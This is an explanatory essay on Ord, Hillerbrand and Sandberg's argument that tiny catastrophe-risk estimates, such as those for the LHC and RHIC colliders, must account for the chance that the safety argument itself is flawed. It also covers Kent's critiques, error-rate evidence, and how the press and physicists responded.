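# Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on tiny risk estimates and the chance that the argument behind them is wrong

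## What the argument says and where it came from

When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if the calculation is right. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that when the calculated probability is tiny, the chance of a hidden mistake can be larger, and the real risk may then be hundreds or thousands of times higher than the published one. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008 and that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The reasoning does not depend on the physics, so it applies to any disaster that experts have declared nearly impossible.

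### The formula

Suppose a team of experts reports that a possible catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. A reader wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, but the experts have only estimated how likely it is if their argument is sound. They can guard against errors in parts of the argument, for instance by supporting the same point in two separate ways. But Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, so doing that takes a further argument about the first one.

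X stands for the event that the catastrophe occurs, A for the case where the safety argument is sound, and not-A for the case where it is flawed. The flaw may lie in the theory (the general science the experts rely on), the model (their picture of the case at hand) or the calculation (their arithmetic or code). If the argument is flawed, the reader can no longer rely on the experts' estimate, but the catastrophe may still not occur, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

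The catastrophe can come about in two ways that exclude each other: it happens and the argument was sound, or it happens and the argument was flawed. Its total probability is the sum of the two. And the probability that two things both hold equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Hence:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

P(X|A), "the probability of X given A", is the estimate printed in the report. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not-A) is the chance that it is flawed, so the two add up to 1. P(X|not-A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The second product, P(X|not-A) P(not-A), is the error term, the part of the total that comes from cases where the argument is flawed.

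In their example Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, and they put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. They also think the catastrophe highly unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 as well. The sum then runs:

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 = 0.000000000999
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- total: 0.000001000999, or just over one in a million

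The total is about a thousand times the stated estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the error term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the experts had made a mistake, rather than that a true one-in-a-billion chance had come up. When the error term is this much larger than the stated estimate, refining the estimate further barely changes the total. If the experts had arrived at one in a trillion, the reader's total would still be one in a million.

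Both 1-in-1,000 figures are assumptions. Records of mistakes in published science offer some basis for estimating the first, but the second is much harder to estimate.

Experts sometimes conclude that a disaster is impossible. In the notation, P(X|A) = 0, so the first product is zero. But the error term keeps the total above zero as long as the argument could be flawed and the catastrophe could happen if it were. "Impossible" therefore means impossible if our present beliefs are correct.

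How much the correction matters depends on the size of the stated estimate. With both of the example's 1-in-1,000 figures held fixed, the formula gives:

| Stated estimate | Corrected total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | hardly any |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubled |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million | about 1,000 times higher |
| zero | 1 in a million | no longer zero |

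The 10% estimate even falls a little. The total is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not-A), so it lies between them, and here P(X|not-A) is smaller. (Ord and colleagues' own illustration has 10% becoming 10.001%, because it simply adds a small error term.) The weighted average also answers an objection they consider, that doubt about an argument might as well lower the risk as raise it. It might for a middling estimate, but one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any value of P(X|not-A) raises the total.

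The stakes also have to be large, because the correction is small in absolute terms. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth worrying about, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which deserves careful examination.

### The colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

The real cases involve two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides heavy nuclei such as gold. Its planners expected about 200 billion gold collisions over ten years. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) mainly collides protons, at higher energies than any accelerator before it. Critics feared that the colliders could cause three kinds of disaster.

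The first is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip it into a lower one. A bubble of the new state would then spread at the speed of light and leave behind a universe apparently unfit for life.

Strangelets are small clumps of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strange matter were stable and a collider made a negatively charged strangelet, it could attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

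The last fear was about microscopic black holes. Physicists expected that if a collider made any, they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed that process, and critics asked what a black hole would do to the Earth if it didn't evaporate.

The main reply to all three is the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space have struck the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, and the Moon and the stars are still there. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this reasoning in 1983 to answer the concern about vacuum decay.

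The cosmic-ray argument is harder to make for strangelets, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its debris forward at great speed, and a strangelet in that debris might break up before it did any harm. Two beams that collide head-on can leave slow-moving debris. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked in 1999 at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often this can happen. They calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of running RHIC, or one in 50 million over its planned ten years.

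### Kent's papers

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, criticized that figure eight years before Ord and colleagues wrote. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) noted that scientists routinely drop hypotheses with a 1% chance of being right, and that research would slow greatly if they did not. But this habit is a bad guide when the risk is a global catastrophe. Kent wrote that a probability of error of one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or even one in a million is then "far from negligible, indeed alarmingly high". To show that a risk lies below some bound, the chance of error in each hypothesis behind the bound must be no higher than the bound itself.

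Kent then looked for hypotheses that fell short. Wit Busza and colleagues, who reviewed RHIC's safety for Brookhaven, had argued from the Moon's survival. But the lunar collisions most like RHIC's, between pairs of very heavy nuclei, are too rare to give a useful bound, and the reassuring figures depended on the assumption that iron nuclei behave like gold nuclei. The supernova argument did not cover strangelets that last between a millionth of a second and a million years. One made in a collider could wreck the Earth, while one formed in space would nearly always decay before a star absorbed it.

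Kent said he was writing as a devil's advocate. He did not claim that the danger was large, and he did not rebut the theoretical reasons for doubting that such strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them.

Kent's rule is stricter than the formula. It requires the chance of error to be as small as the bound itself, which assumes the worst case, that catastrophe is certain once a hypothesis fails. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has only the bound to go on. Ord and colleagues replace it with an explicit quantity, P(X|not-A). If that quantity is small, a fairly high chance of error may be tolerable, but someone has to estimate how small it is.

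In a companion paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000 and published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, Kent (2003) asked how small a risk of this kind must be before anyone may take it. He multiplied the bounds by the world's population. Even a bound of one in 50 million is compatible with an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious of the lunar bounds with 60,000. Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues had inferred that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues had said that a bound of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but by then, as Kent understood it, the US government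 had authorised the experiments partly because of the original text.

The same paper contains an older example of this worry. In the 1940s Emil Konopinski and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They added that there was a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way than their analysis covered, in which case its conclusions might not hold. They were describing not-A, though they didn't use that term or estimate its probability.

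### From blog post to journal article

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Probing the Improbable*, were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a small Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Ord is a moral philosopher. Hillerbrand, who later moved to Karlsruhe, works on the philosophy of science and had written on uncertainty in climate models. Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience. His history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), includes a photograph of a whiteboard from April 2008 where he tried to work out how fast a strangelet or a black hole would grow inside a planet.

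That same month Ord published a short post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. It contains no formula and considers only failures of theory. Ord wrote that a physicist of the late nineteenth century would have seen no chance of an experiment curving space and time, and would have been as certain of this as the LHC's directors were of their own figures. Modern physicists had less excuse for certainty, since they knew that their theories did not properly join relativity to quantum mechanics. Ord concluded that the true chance of disaster was impossible to calculate precisely but "much higher than the stated odds". The historical comparison is better support for the claim that the chance can't be calculated precisely than for the claim that it is much higher. A theory can be wrong without being wrong in a way that endangers anyone, and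 the post doesn't discuss how often errors in theory create danger.

Sandberg, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), replied on 15 April that the point was "simple but important", and that it was unclear what the right kind of estimate would be. Sandberg compared the situation to drawing from an urn of black and white balls after a demon has tampered with it. The urn may now contain red balls, or frogs, but ordinary probability theory assumes that one knows what could come out. A commenter under Ord's post raised the same question and mentioned Kent's critique. The reply, which addresses the commenter as Anders, said that nobody was asking for a precise figure, only for honesty about how far the published ones could be trusted.

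The argument had its full form by July, when the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg's abstract for their talk, *Probing the Improbable*, already lists flaws in theory, model and calculation. Dar was also on the programme, as was Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had just co-written the main analysis of black holes at the LHC. Ord gave the talk, and Oxford put the recording online the following year as *Probing the Improbable* (2009).

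The preprint followed in October 2008, now with Ord as first author. It cites Kent's second paper in a footnote about misstated probabilities in the RHIC safety papers. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the article, *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010), in March 2010. Its abstract differs from the preprint's in spelling and a few small words. The one-in-a-billion example and its two chances of 1 in 1,000 come from the preprint and appear in neither abstract.

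The Oxford Martin School, which housed the institute, summed up Ord and colleagues' article as concluding that the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates. Ord and colleagues are more careful in the preprint, where they call their collider numbers illustrative and note that the black hole analysis never gave a probability to correct. They did not want CERN's safety report to be the last word, and they asked for further work on how likely its argument was to be flawed and how likely disaster would be if it were.

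## Estimating the chance that a safety argument is flawed

### Theory, model and calculation

The 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the one-in-a-billion example was an assumption. To estimate the figure for a real argument, Ord and colleagues break soundness into three conditions. T means that the theories behind the argument are adequate, M that the model built from them is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. The argument is sound only if all three hold, and the chance of that is:

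P(T,M,C) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate, given that the theory is adequate. The last factor, P(C), should strictly be P(C|M,T), but Ord and colleagues drop the condition because arithmetic can be right or wrong regardless of the model's merits. Suppose an analyst puts the theory at 99.9%, the model at 99% and the arithmetic at 99.9%. The product is 98.8%, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, most of it in the model. Perfect arithmetic would lower that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

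A theory or model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. This is a weaker requirement than being true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for predicting the path of an asteroid but not the orbits of electrons.

Risk analysts often distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. For an asteroid, parameter uncertainty is doubt about positions, speeds and masses, while model uncertainty includes doubt about whether the pull of other planets can be ignored. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out errors in the underlying scientific theory and in the calculations. Analysts also won't list a mistake they haven't noticed under either heading. Calculation errors caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. Another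 calculation error, in a search routine in the standard Java library, went unnoticed for nine years because the routine fails only on very large lists. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model that was too narrow.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows why the formula contains P(M|T) rather than P(M). Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate an age of 20 to 40 million years, which is more than a hundred times too low. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Today that omission would be a flaw in the model, but in Kelvin's day it was a flaw in the theory, and a model of the cooling Earth built on the physics of the time would have the same flaw. Theory and model failures therefore tend to occur together, so an analyst can't estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them.

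It is also less safe than it looks to treat the calculation as independent of the rest of the argument. Ord and colleagues mention expectation bias, the tendency of scientists to reach the answer they want. People check a surprising answer harder than one they expected, so a calculation error that agrees with a faulty model is more likely to go unnoticed.

### What the error rates measure

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow error rates from other kinds of work.

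Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg begin with how often journals retract published papers. They cite a 2007 study in which Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted 6.3 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Cokol and colleagues also estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues conclude that 1 in 1,000 was a rather optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed, since a paper can be badly flawed without anyone noticing.

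The raw retraction rate has since risen to the bottom of that range. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that the rate had been doubling about every 5.6 years. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, counted 11 retractions per 10,000 papers published from 2000 to 2024, and about 41 per 10,000 for 2022 alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute the recent retractions mainly to systematic fraud, above all faked peer reviews, so the higher rate doesn't confirm the 2007 estimate.

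Ord and colleagues set fraud aside, citing a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest error. Later work attributed most retractions to misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012), researchers compared retraction notices with news stories and official misconduct reports, changed the stated cause in 158 cases, and attributed 21.3% of retractions to error and 67.4% to misconduct. If only a fifth of the retractions in Cokol's modelled range were for honest error, the range would fall to between 0.02% and 0.2%. An estimate of one in 1,000 would then be near the middle of that range. Retraction rates also vary by field. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the combined rate for electrical engineering and computer science is about ten times the rate for physics.

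Ord and colleagues estimate how often people make arithmetic errors by using data from hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill. Studies of drug charts found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so staff got roughly 1% to 2% of doses wrong. People who estimate risks have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and settle on an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. Extending the hospital figures to physicists is a guess, and some wrong doses may come from mix-ups rather than miscalculations.

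Published statistics are closer to the work in a safety report. In *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) recomputed the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, for results that gave enough detail, and compared it with the printed value. The two didn't match in 21 of 181 results in *Nature* and 7 of 63 in the *British Medical Journal*, or about 11% in each. Most of the mismatches were probably rounding or copying errors, such as a printed 0.014 where the other numbers gave 0.0014. Of the 27 errors they could assess, only one would have changed whether the result counted as significant, which is 0.4% of the 244 results checked.

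A much larger check of psychology papers, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found a similar gap, with 9.7% of p-values inconsistent but only 1.4% grossly so. García-Berthou and Alcaraz also made a mistake, though the 11% does not depend on it. They inferred careless rounding from the last digits of the statistics in *Nature*, but *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* showed that their test was invalid and that a correct one found nothing unusual.

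Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. The rate can be this high even if mistakes in individual formulas are rare, because a large spreadsheet contains many formulas. If each of 1,000 formulas had an independent 0.2% chance of a mistake, the spreadsheet would have an 86% chance of containing at least one.

None of these rates measures what a reader of a safety report needs to know, the chance of an error serious enough to leave the conclusion unsupported. Counts of slips overestimate that chance because most slips are unimportant, while counts of retractions for honest error underestimate it because an error has to be found before it can lead to a retraction.

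### The RHIC estimate

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz needed about 30 steps to reach their bound on the strangelet risk, two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues suppose that each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in calculation or modelling. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the bound. Even if only one step could be wrong, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance, that chance would be 50,000 times the bound. These assumptions are generous to the argument, since Ord and colleagues' own figure for a simple calculation is a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, which would give a total of 3% over 30 steps.

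The 0.3% is the chance of an error, not of a disaster. Using it as the chance that the argument fails assumes that any error would invalidate the argument. But a step that was wrong by a factor of two might only double the bound, from two in a billion to four in a billion, which would have reassured people about as well.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The cosmic-ray argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. But observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so even if collisions in space often destroyed planets, the few remaining observers would see the same unbroken record of safety that we do.

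Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when observers would appear. Sandberg (2015), in *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, summarises their reasoning that if the universe were very dangerous, we should expect to find ourselves early in its history, but we are fairly late. That puts the natural risk below one in a billion per year. Using the Brookhaven review's analysis, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that accelerators add less than one in a trillion per year.

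The repaired bound was 2,000 times lower than the one from Dar and colleagues. Experts had missed a flaw in an argument with the highest possible stakes, and correcting it made the collider look safer. This is only one case, and the flaw matters most for inferences from the Earth's own survival. It matters less for the supernova rate, which Dar and colleagues relied on, because astronomers can watch other stars explode without being destroyed themselves. The repair also has weak points, since it depends on a complex model of how planets form and on basic principles of reasoning about observers, which experts dispute.

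### Which past arguments to compare with

A failure rate taken from biomedical papers or hospital wards is useful for judging a safety argument only to the extent that the cases are comparable. Critics of the preprint thought that Ord and colleagues had chosen a poor reference class, which is the set of past arguments that an analyst uses to judge a new one.

Brotherton (2009), an astronomer, objected that the safety case for the LHC was nothing like an average paper, because very good physicists had done the work, the rest of the field had checked it, and critics had spent years looking for mistakes. Brotherton did not believe anyone could assess the chance of error in such a case, "except to say it is smaller than usual". Physicists can also test some tiny probabilities directly. A given proton has almost no chance of decaying this year, but an experiment can watch an enormous number of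 protons. Ord and colleagues accept this point and note that lotteries depend on it. The nearest equivalent for colliders is the cosmic-ray record.

In Brotherton's own field, astronomers in the early 1990s put the chance that a certain type of quasar (the very bright core of a distant galaxy) would be a strong radio source at one in a trillion. Brotherton reported five of them in 1998, and astronomers now know of hundreds. The earlier surveys had not covered the possibilities evenly. Brotherton doesn't regard the calculation as a mistake, because the astronomers presumably stated their assumptions and one turned out to be false. But anyone who relied on their estimate would still have been misled.

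Who checked the LHC's safety case also affects how much credit it should get for being checked. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, reports that all but one member of CERN's 2003 safety panel came from outside the laboratory, but only one member of the 2008 panel did. CERN's spokesman answered that the 2008 study had been peer reviewed and endorsed by the laboratory's scientific policy committee, which consisted of outside scientists. John Ellis, a CERN theorist on the 2008 panel, called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Reviewers who are sure of the answer can still catch a wrong sign or unit, but they have little reason to look for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

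Komponisto, a user of the forum LessWrong, made a more general objection in *Advancing Certainty* (2010). Komponisto argued that if science was wrong before, the right response is to find out why and remove the cause. Once scientists have understood Kelvin's mistake, it is weaker evidence against their own calculations. Komponisto also argued that doubt needs reasons, like any other belief, and that a general unease about human error is not enough to overrule a precise result.

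But Kelvin's generation could have said the same. They knew what had been wrong with phlogiston and caloric, the imaginary substances that earlier scientists had used to explain burning and heat, and they no longer made those mistakes, but they still went wrong because they didn't know about radioactivity. The relevant record is how often theories have failed after scientists had corrected every fault they knew about, and Kelvin's error belongs in that record. Komponisto's advice works better for arithmetic and familiar modelling errors, where people can use a list of past mistakes to decide what to check.

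Ord and colleagues think it would be very bold to put the chance that the LHC's safety argument is flawed much below 1 in 1,000, though they grant 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument. Sandberg's 2015 post uses 1% in passing for arguments of this kind. We can't tell from the available error rates which figure is closest to the truth. But all three are far above one in a billion, so whichever is used, the reader still has to ask how likely disaster would be if the argument were flawed.

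### Making an error less likely

To reduce the chance of error, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently. They also suggest dividing the assessment between a "blue" team, which tries to estimate the risk objectively, and a "red" team of devil's advocates, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would then criticise each other over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, although they offer no data for this.

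The methods catch different errors. A group that reruns the same model will find arithmetic mistakes but will repeat a bad assumption, which a red team is more likely to spot. If the theory itself is wrong, the best protection is a separate argument that doesn't use it.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC combines separate arguments in this way. Peskin (2008) explains in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* that if space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. These should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds through Hawking radiation, a theory supported by many calculations from different starting points.

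If the theory is wrong and the black holes last, most of them would still form from colliding quarks and carry electric charge, and a charged black hole stops within a few tens of metres of matter. Cosmic rays would have been leaving such black holes in the Earth for billions of years, so a dangerous one would have to lose its charge. Those made by cosmic rays could then pass through the planet, while a slower one from the LHC stayed behind. To lose its charge, a black hole would have to absorb another quark. That process is closely related to Hawking radiation, so physicists expect that a black hole that can't evaporate can't lose its charge either.

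Giddings and Mangano also calculated how fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth if this is wrong as well, and the black holes are both stable and neutral. In some versions of the theory, it would take 100 billion years to consume the planet, far longer than the planet will last. In others, it might take only thousands of years. But white dwarfs are vastly denser than rock, and neutron stars are denser still, so these stars would trap even neutral black holes made by cosmic rays. A trapped black hole would consume a white dwarf ten thousand times faster than it would consume the Earth. Astronomers know of many such stars that are more than a billion years old.

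There is danger only if all three arguments fail. The chance of that is the chance that the evaporation argument fails, times the chance that the charge argument fails if the evaporation argument has, times the chance that the argument from dense stars fails if both of the others have. In a comment under Brotherton's post, a critic of the LHC quoted a 2004 survey in which 15 estimates of the chance that black holes don't evaporate ranged from zero to 50%, with a median of 2%. If we take 2% for evaporation and, for illustration, 10% for charge and 1% for dense stars, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 50,000.

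These conditions weaken the charge argument most. If black holes don't radiate, physicists have already misunderstood them, so their claims about charge deserve less trust than they do today. The argument from dense stars is weakened less, because it relies on stars that astronomers have observed and on how matter falls into a black hole.

Multiplying without such conditions can produce absurdly small numbers. Sandberg's *It is hard not to write satire* (2008) discusses a claim made in court that the liquid helium in the LHC's cooling system might explode through cold fusion. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments in a rebuttal by the physicists Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath, including that people had long used liquid helium in many other places and that fusion would require three helium nuclei to combine. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of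 all seven failing would be 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be 10⁻¹⁴.

Both products assume that the failures are unrelated. Suppose instead that there is a chance s of a single mistake that undoes all seven arguments, for example a false belief about helium on which they all depend. With 1 in 1,000 for each separate failure, the chance that all seven fail becomes s + (1 − s) × 10⁻²¹:

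| Chance of a shared mistake (s) | Chance that all seven arguments fail |
|---|---|
| zero | 1 in a billion trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If there is even a minute chance that the arguments share a mistake, the other seven numbers no longer matter. Sandberg's 10⁻²¹ can be corrected in the same way as the one-in-a-billion report, since it holds only if the arguments are independent. This is no reason to worry about the helium, because the figures give the chance that the rebuttal fails, and a failed rebuttal would not make the explosion likely.

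Physicists can't write seven arguments against every disaster somebody imagines. Sandberg had tried to rule out just one scenario, called "dark fire", and found it surprisingly hard. The 2015 post therefore recommends arguing backwards. In a forward argument, physicists start from a particular cause, such as a black hole, and work out whether it would lead to disaster. In a backward argument, they start from the disaster, work out what would have to be true for it to happen, and check whether observations allow it. The cosmic-ray argument is a backward argument, and it covers any planet-destroying effect of energetic collisions, including effects nobody has proposed.

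Sandberg argues that a backward argument can be more useful than a forward one even when it is less likely to be right. Suppose there are ten equally probable disasters, and a correct argument removes the risks it covers while a wrong one changes nothing. A forward argument that covers one disaster and has a 90% chance of being right removes 9% of the total expected risk. A backward argument with a 45% chance of being right removes 45%, because it covers all ten.

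The drawback is that the case for safety from all ten disasters now depends on one argument, so a mistake in it would weaken the case for all ten. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found had this effect, because it weakened every argument that a danger must be small because the Earth has survived. Sandberg recommends having several broad arguments that overlap but rest on different assumptions, and the post asks for a few papers to back up Tegmark and Bostrom's.

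## Estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed

Even if a safety argument is quite likely to be flawed, the risk may be almost exactly what the experts estimated. That depends on P(X|not-A), the chance that the catastrophe happens if their argument is flawed.

### When the error term takes over

The error term is the larger part of the total when

P(X|not-A) P(not-A) > P(X|A) P(A)

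Dividing both sides by P(X|A) and by P(not-A) gives

P(X|not-A) / P(X|A) > P(A) / P(not-A)

The right-hand side is the odds that the argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, those odds are 999 to 1, so the catastrophe must be more than 999 times as likely given a flawed argument as given a sound one. If the ratio is far higher than that, the error term swamps the stated estimate and practically sets the total by itself. With a stated estimate of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the totals are:

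| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |

In their abstract, Ord and colleagues call an estimate suspect if it is "dwarfed by the chance that the argument itself is flawed". The estimates in all three rows meet that description, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a million times the stated estimate. But in the last row the total doesn't change. A likely flaw is a reason to consider P(X|not-A), and doing so may show that the experts' figure was about right.

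### The decision about the LHC

Ord and colleagues worked out how small the error term would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. They counted the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time, leaving out all future generations. They treated a chance p of that loss as at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. A risk-averse person would count it as worse, so both simplifications favour the collider.

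If l is the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept, then 6.5 billion × P(X) can't exceed l. The error term is only part of P(X), so it has to satisfy

P(X|not-A) P(not-A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the error term must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000. In that case, P(X|not-A) must be below 0.15%. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, P(X|not-A) must be below 0.015%.

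They admitted that we have very little idea what P(X|not-A) is, but they thought it would be too bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They could not find a plausible set of the three numbers that met the limit without needing considerable defence. They did not conclude that the true figure was above 0.15%, or that the LHC was dangerous. When a Wikipedia article suggested otherwise, Sandberg objected in 2015 on its talk page, *Talk:Safety of high-energy particle collision experiments*, that they were criticising the risk assessment, not claiming that there was a relevant risk.

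Ord and colleagues' conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. If nobody knows P(X|not-A), it could be 5% or one in a billion, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either figure. They put the burden on the people who want to run the machine, which is reasonable when everyone else shares the risk. But this is a judgement about responsibility and doesn't follow from the formula.

The limit of 1,000 deaths also doesn't account for the experiment's benefits. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared risk and benefit in *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, an April 2008 post on the Uehiro Centre's blog. If running the collider for a week has a chance p of destroying all present and future value, its expected value is positive only if it would otherwise increase that value by a fraction greater than p/(1 − p). At a risk of one in a billion, the increase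 must be more than a billionth. Shackel thought a week of physics obviously wouldn't achieve that. Sandberg replied that CERN might have done that much good. Another commenter pointed out that reasonable assumptions about the value of the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so the benefit may or may not outweigh the risk.

### Mangano's objection and the press

Michelangelo Mangano of CERN heard Ord present the argument at the Oxford conference in July 2008. Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, reported in *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* that Ord concluded CERN should not switch the collider on, a stronger conclusion than the preprint's. Mangano "objected furiously" that one could apply the 1 in 1,000 figure to anything. Ord answered that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's survival, because people can put right the results of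 other experiments. Bailey asked whether Ord could name another such threatening experiment, and Ord reluctantly said no.

Mangano was right that the 1 in 1,000 figure applies to everything. It is a failure rate for arguments in general, so it can't show that a collider is more dangerous than a toaster. Ord's answer explains when the correction is worth making, but not why the corrected risk should be high. Ord needed a value for P(X|not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, to explain that.

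Ord did have an estimate of P(X|not-A) in mind. Bailey's headline implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom, but the magazine later added a correction in which Ord put the overall chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, that range implies a P(X|not-A) between 0.1% and 10%. The range also implies between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths, and even the low end exceeds the limit of 1,000. The preprint, which followed in October, gives no such estimate.

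Bailey was unpersuaded because trillions of such collisions had already occurred in nature and Tegmark and Bostrom had put the annual risk at one in a trillion. But that estimate also holds only if their argument is sound.

The preprint reached newspapers and blogs in early 2009. The Future of Humanity Institute (2009) lists a *Guardian* opinion piece of 24 January that cited the work, and *New Scientist* covered it four days later. A digest of the *New Scientist* article, the Kurzweil Library's *How do we know the LHC really is safe?* (2009), explains the formula correctly but gives the LHC's risk as "around 10^9 per year". The exponent is missing its minus sign, and CERN's black hole analysis had given no probability.

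KentuckyFC wrote in *Miscalculation Invalidates LHC Safety Assurances*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that Oxford physicists had found "a massive miscalculation". Ord and colleagues had argued only that CERN's work might contain a miscalculation, and they had not found one. Readers corrected the headline in the discussion, and one quoted Mark Buchanan's remark in *New Scientist* that having no reasonable assurance of safety is not the same as being in danger.

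A year later, a Bloomberg column, *Atom Smasher Exposes Hole in Earth's Defenses* (Hassett, 2010), repeated the wrong numbers. It gave Ord's range as one in 1,000 to one in a million, with an upper end ten times too high. Hassett wrote that if Ord's numbers were right, the LHC was "the biggest policy error of all time".

### How physicists answered the worry

Physicists who wrote for the public mostly addressed the fear of the LHC in general and didn't discuss the formula. In *Talking About LHC Safety*, published a month before the preprint, Carroll (2008) argued that the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars is enough to make the case for safety, even without confidence in anyone's understanding of high-energy physics. John Ellis told Cartlidge that every new speculation about accelerators "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument".

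This is a good reason to lower P(not-A), but it doesn't help us estimate P(X|not-A). If the flaw is in the cosmic-ray argument, we can't use that argument to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

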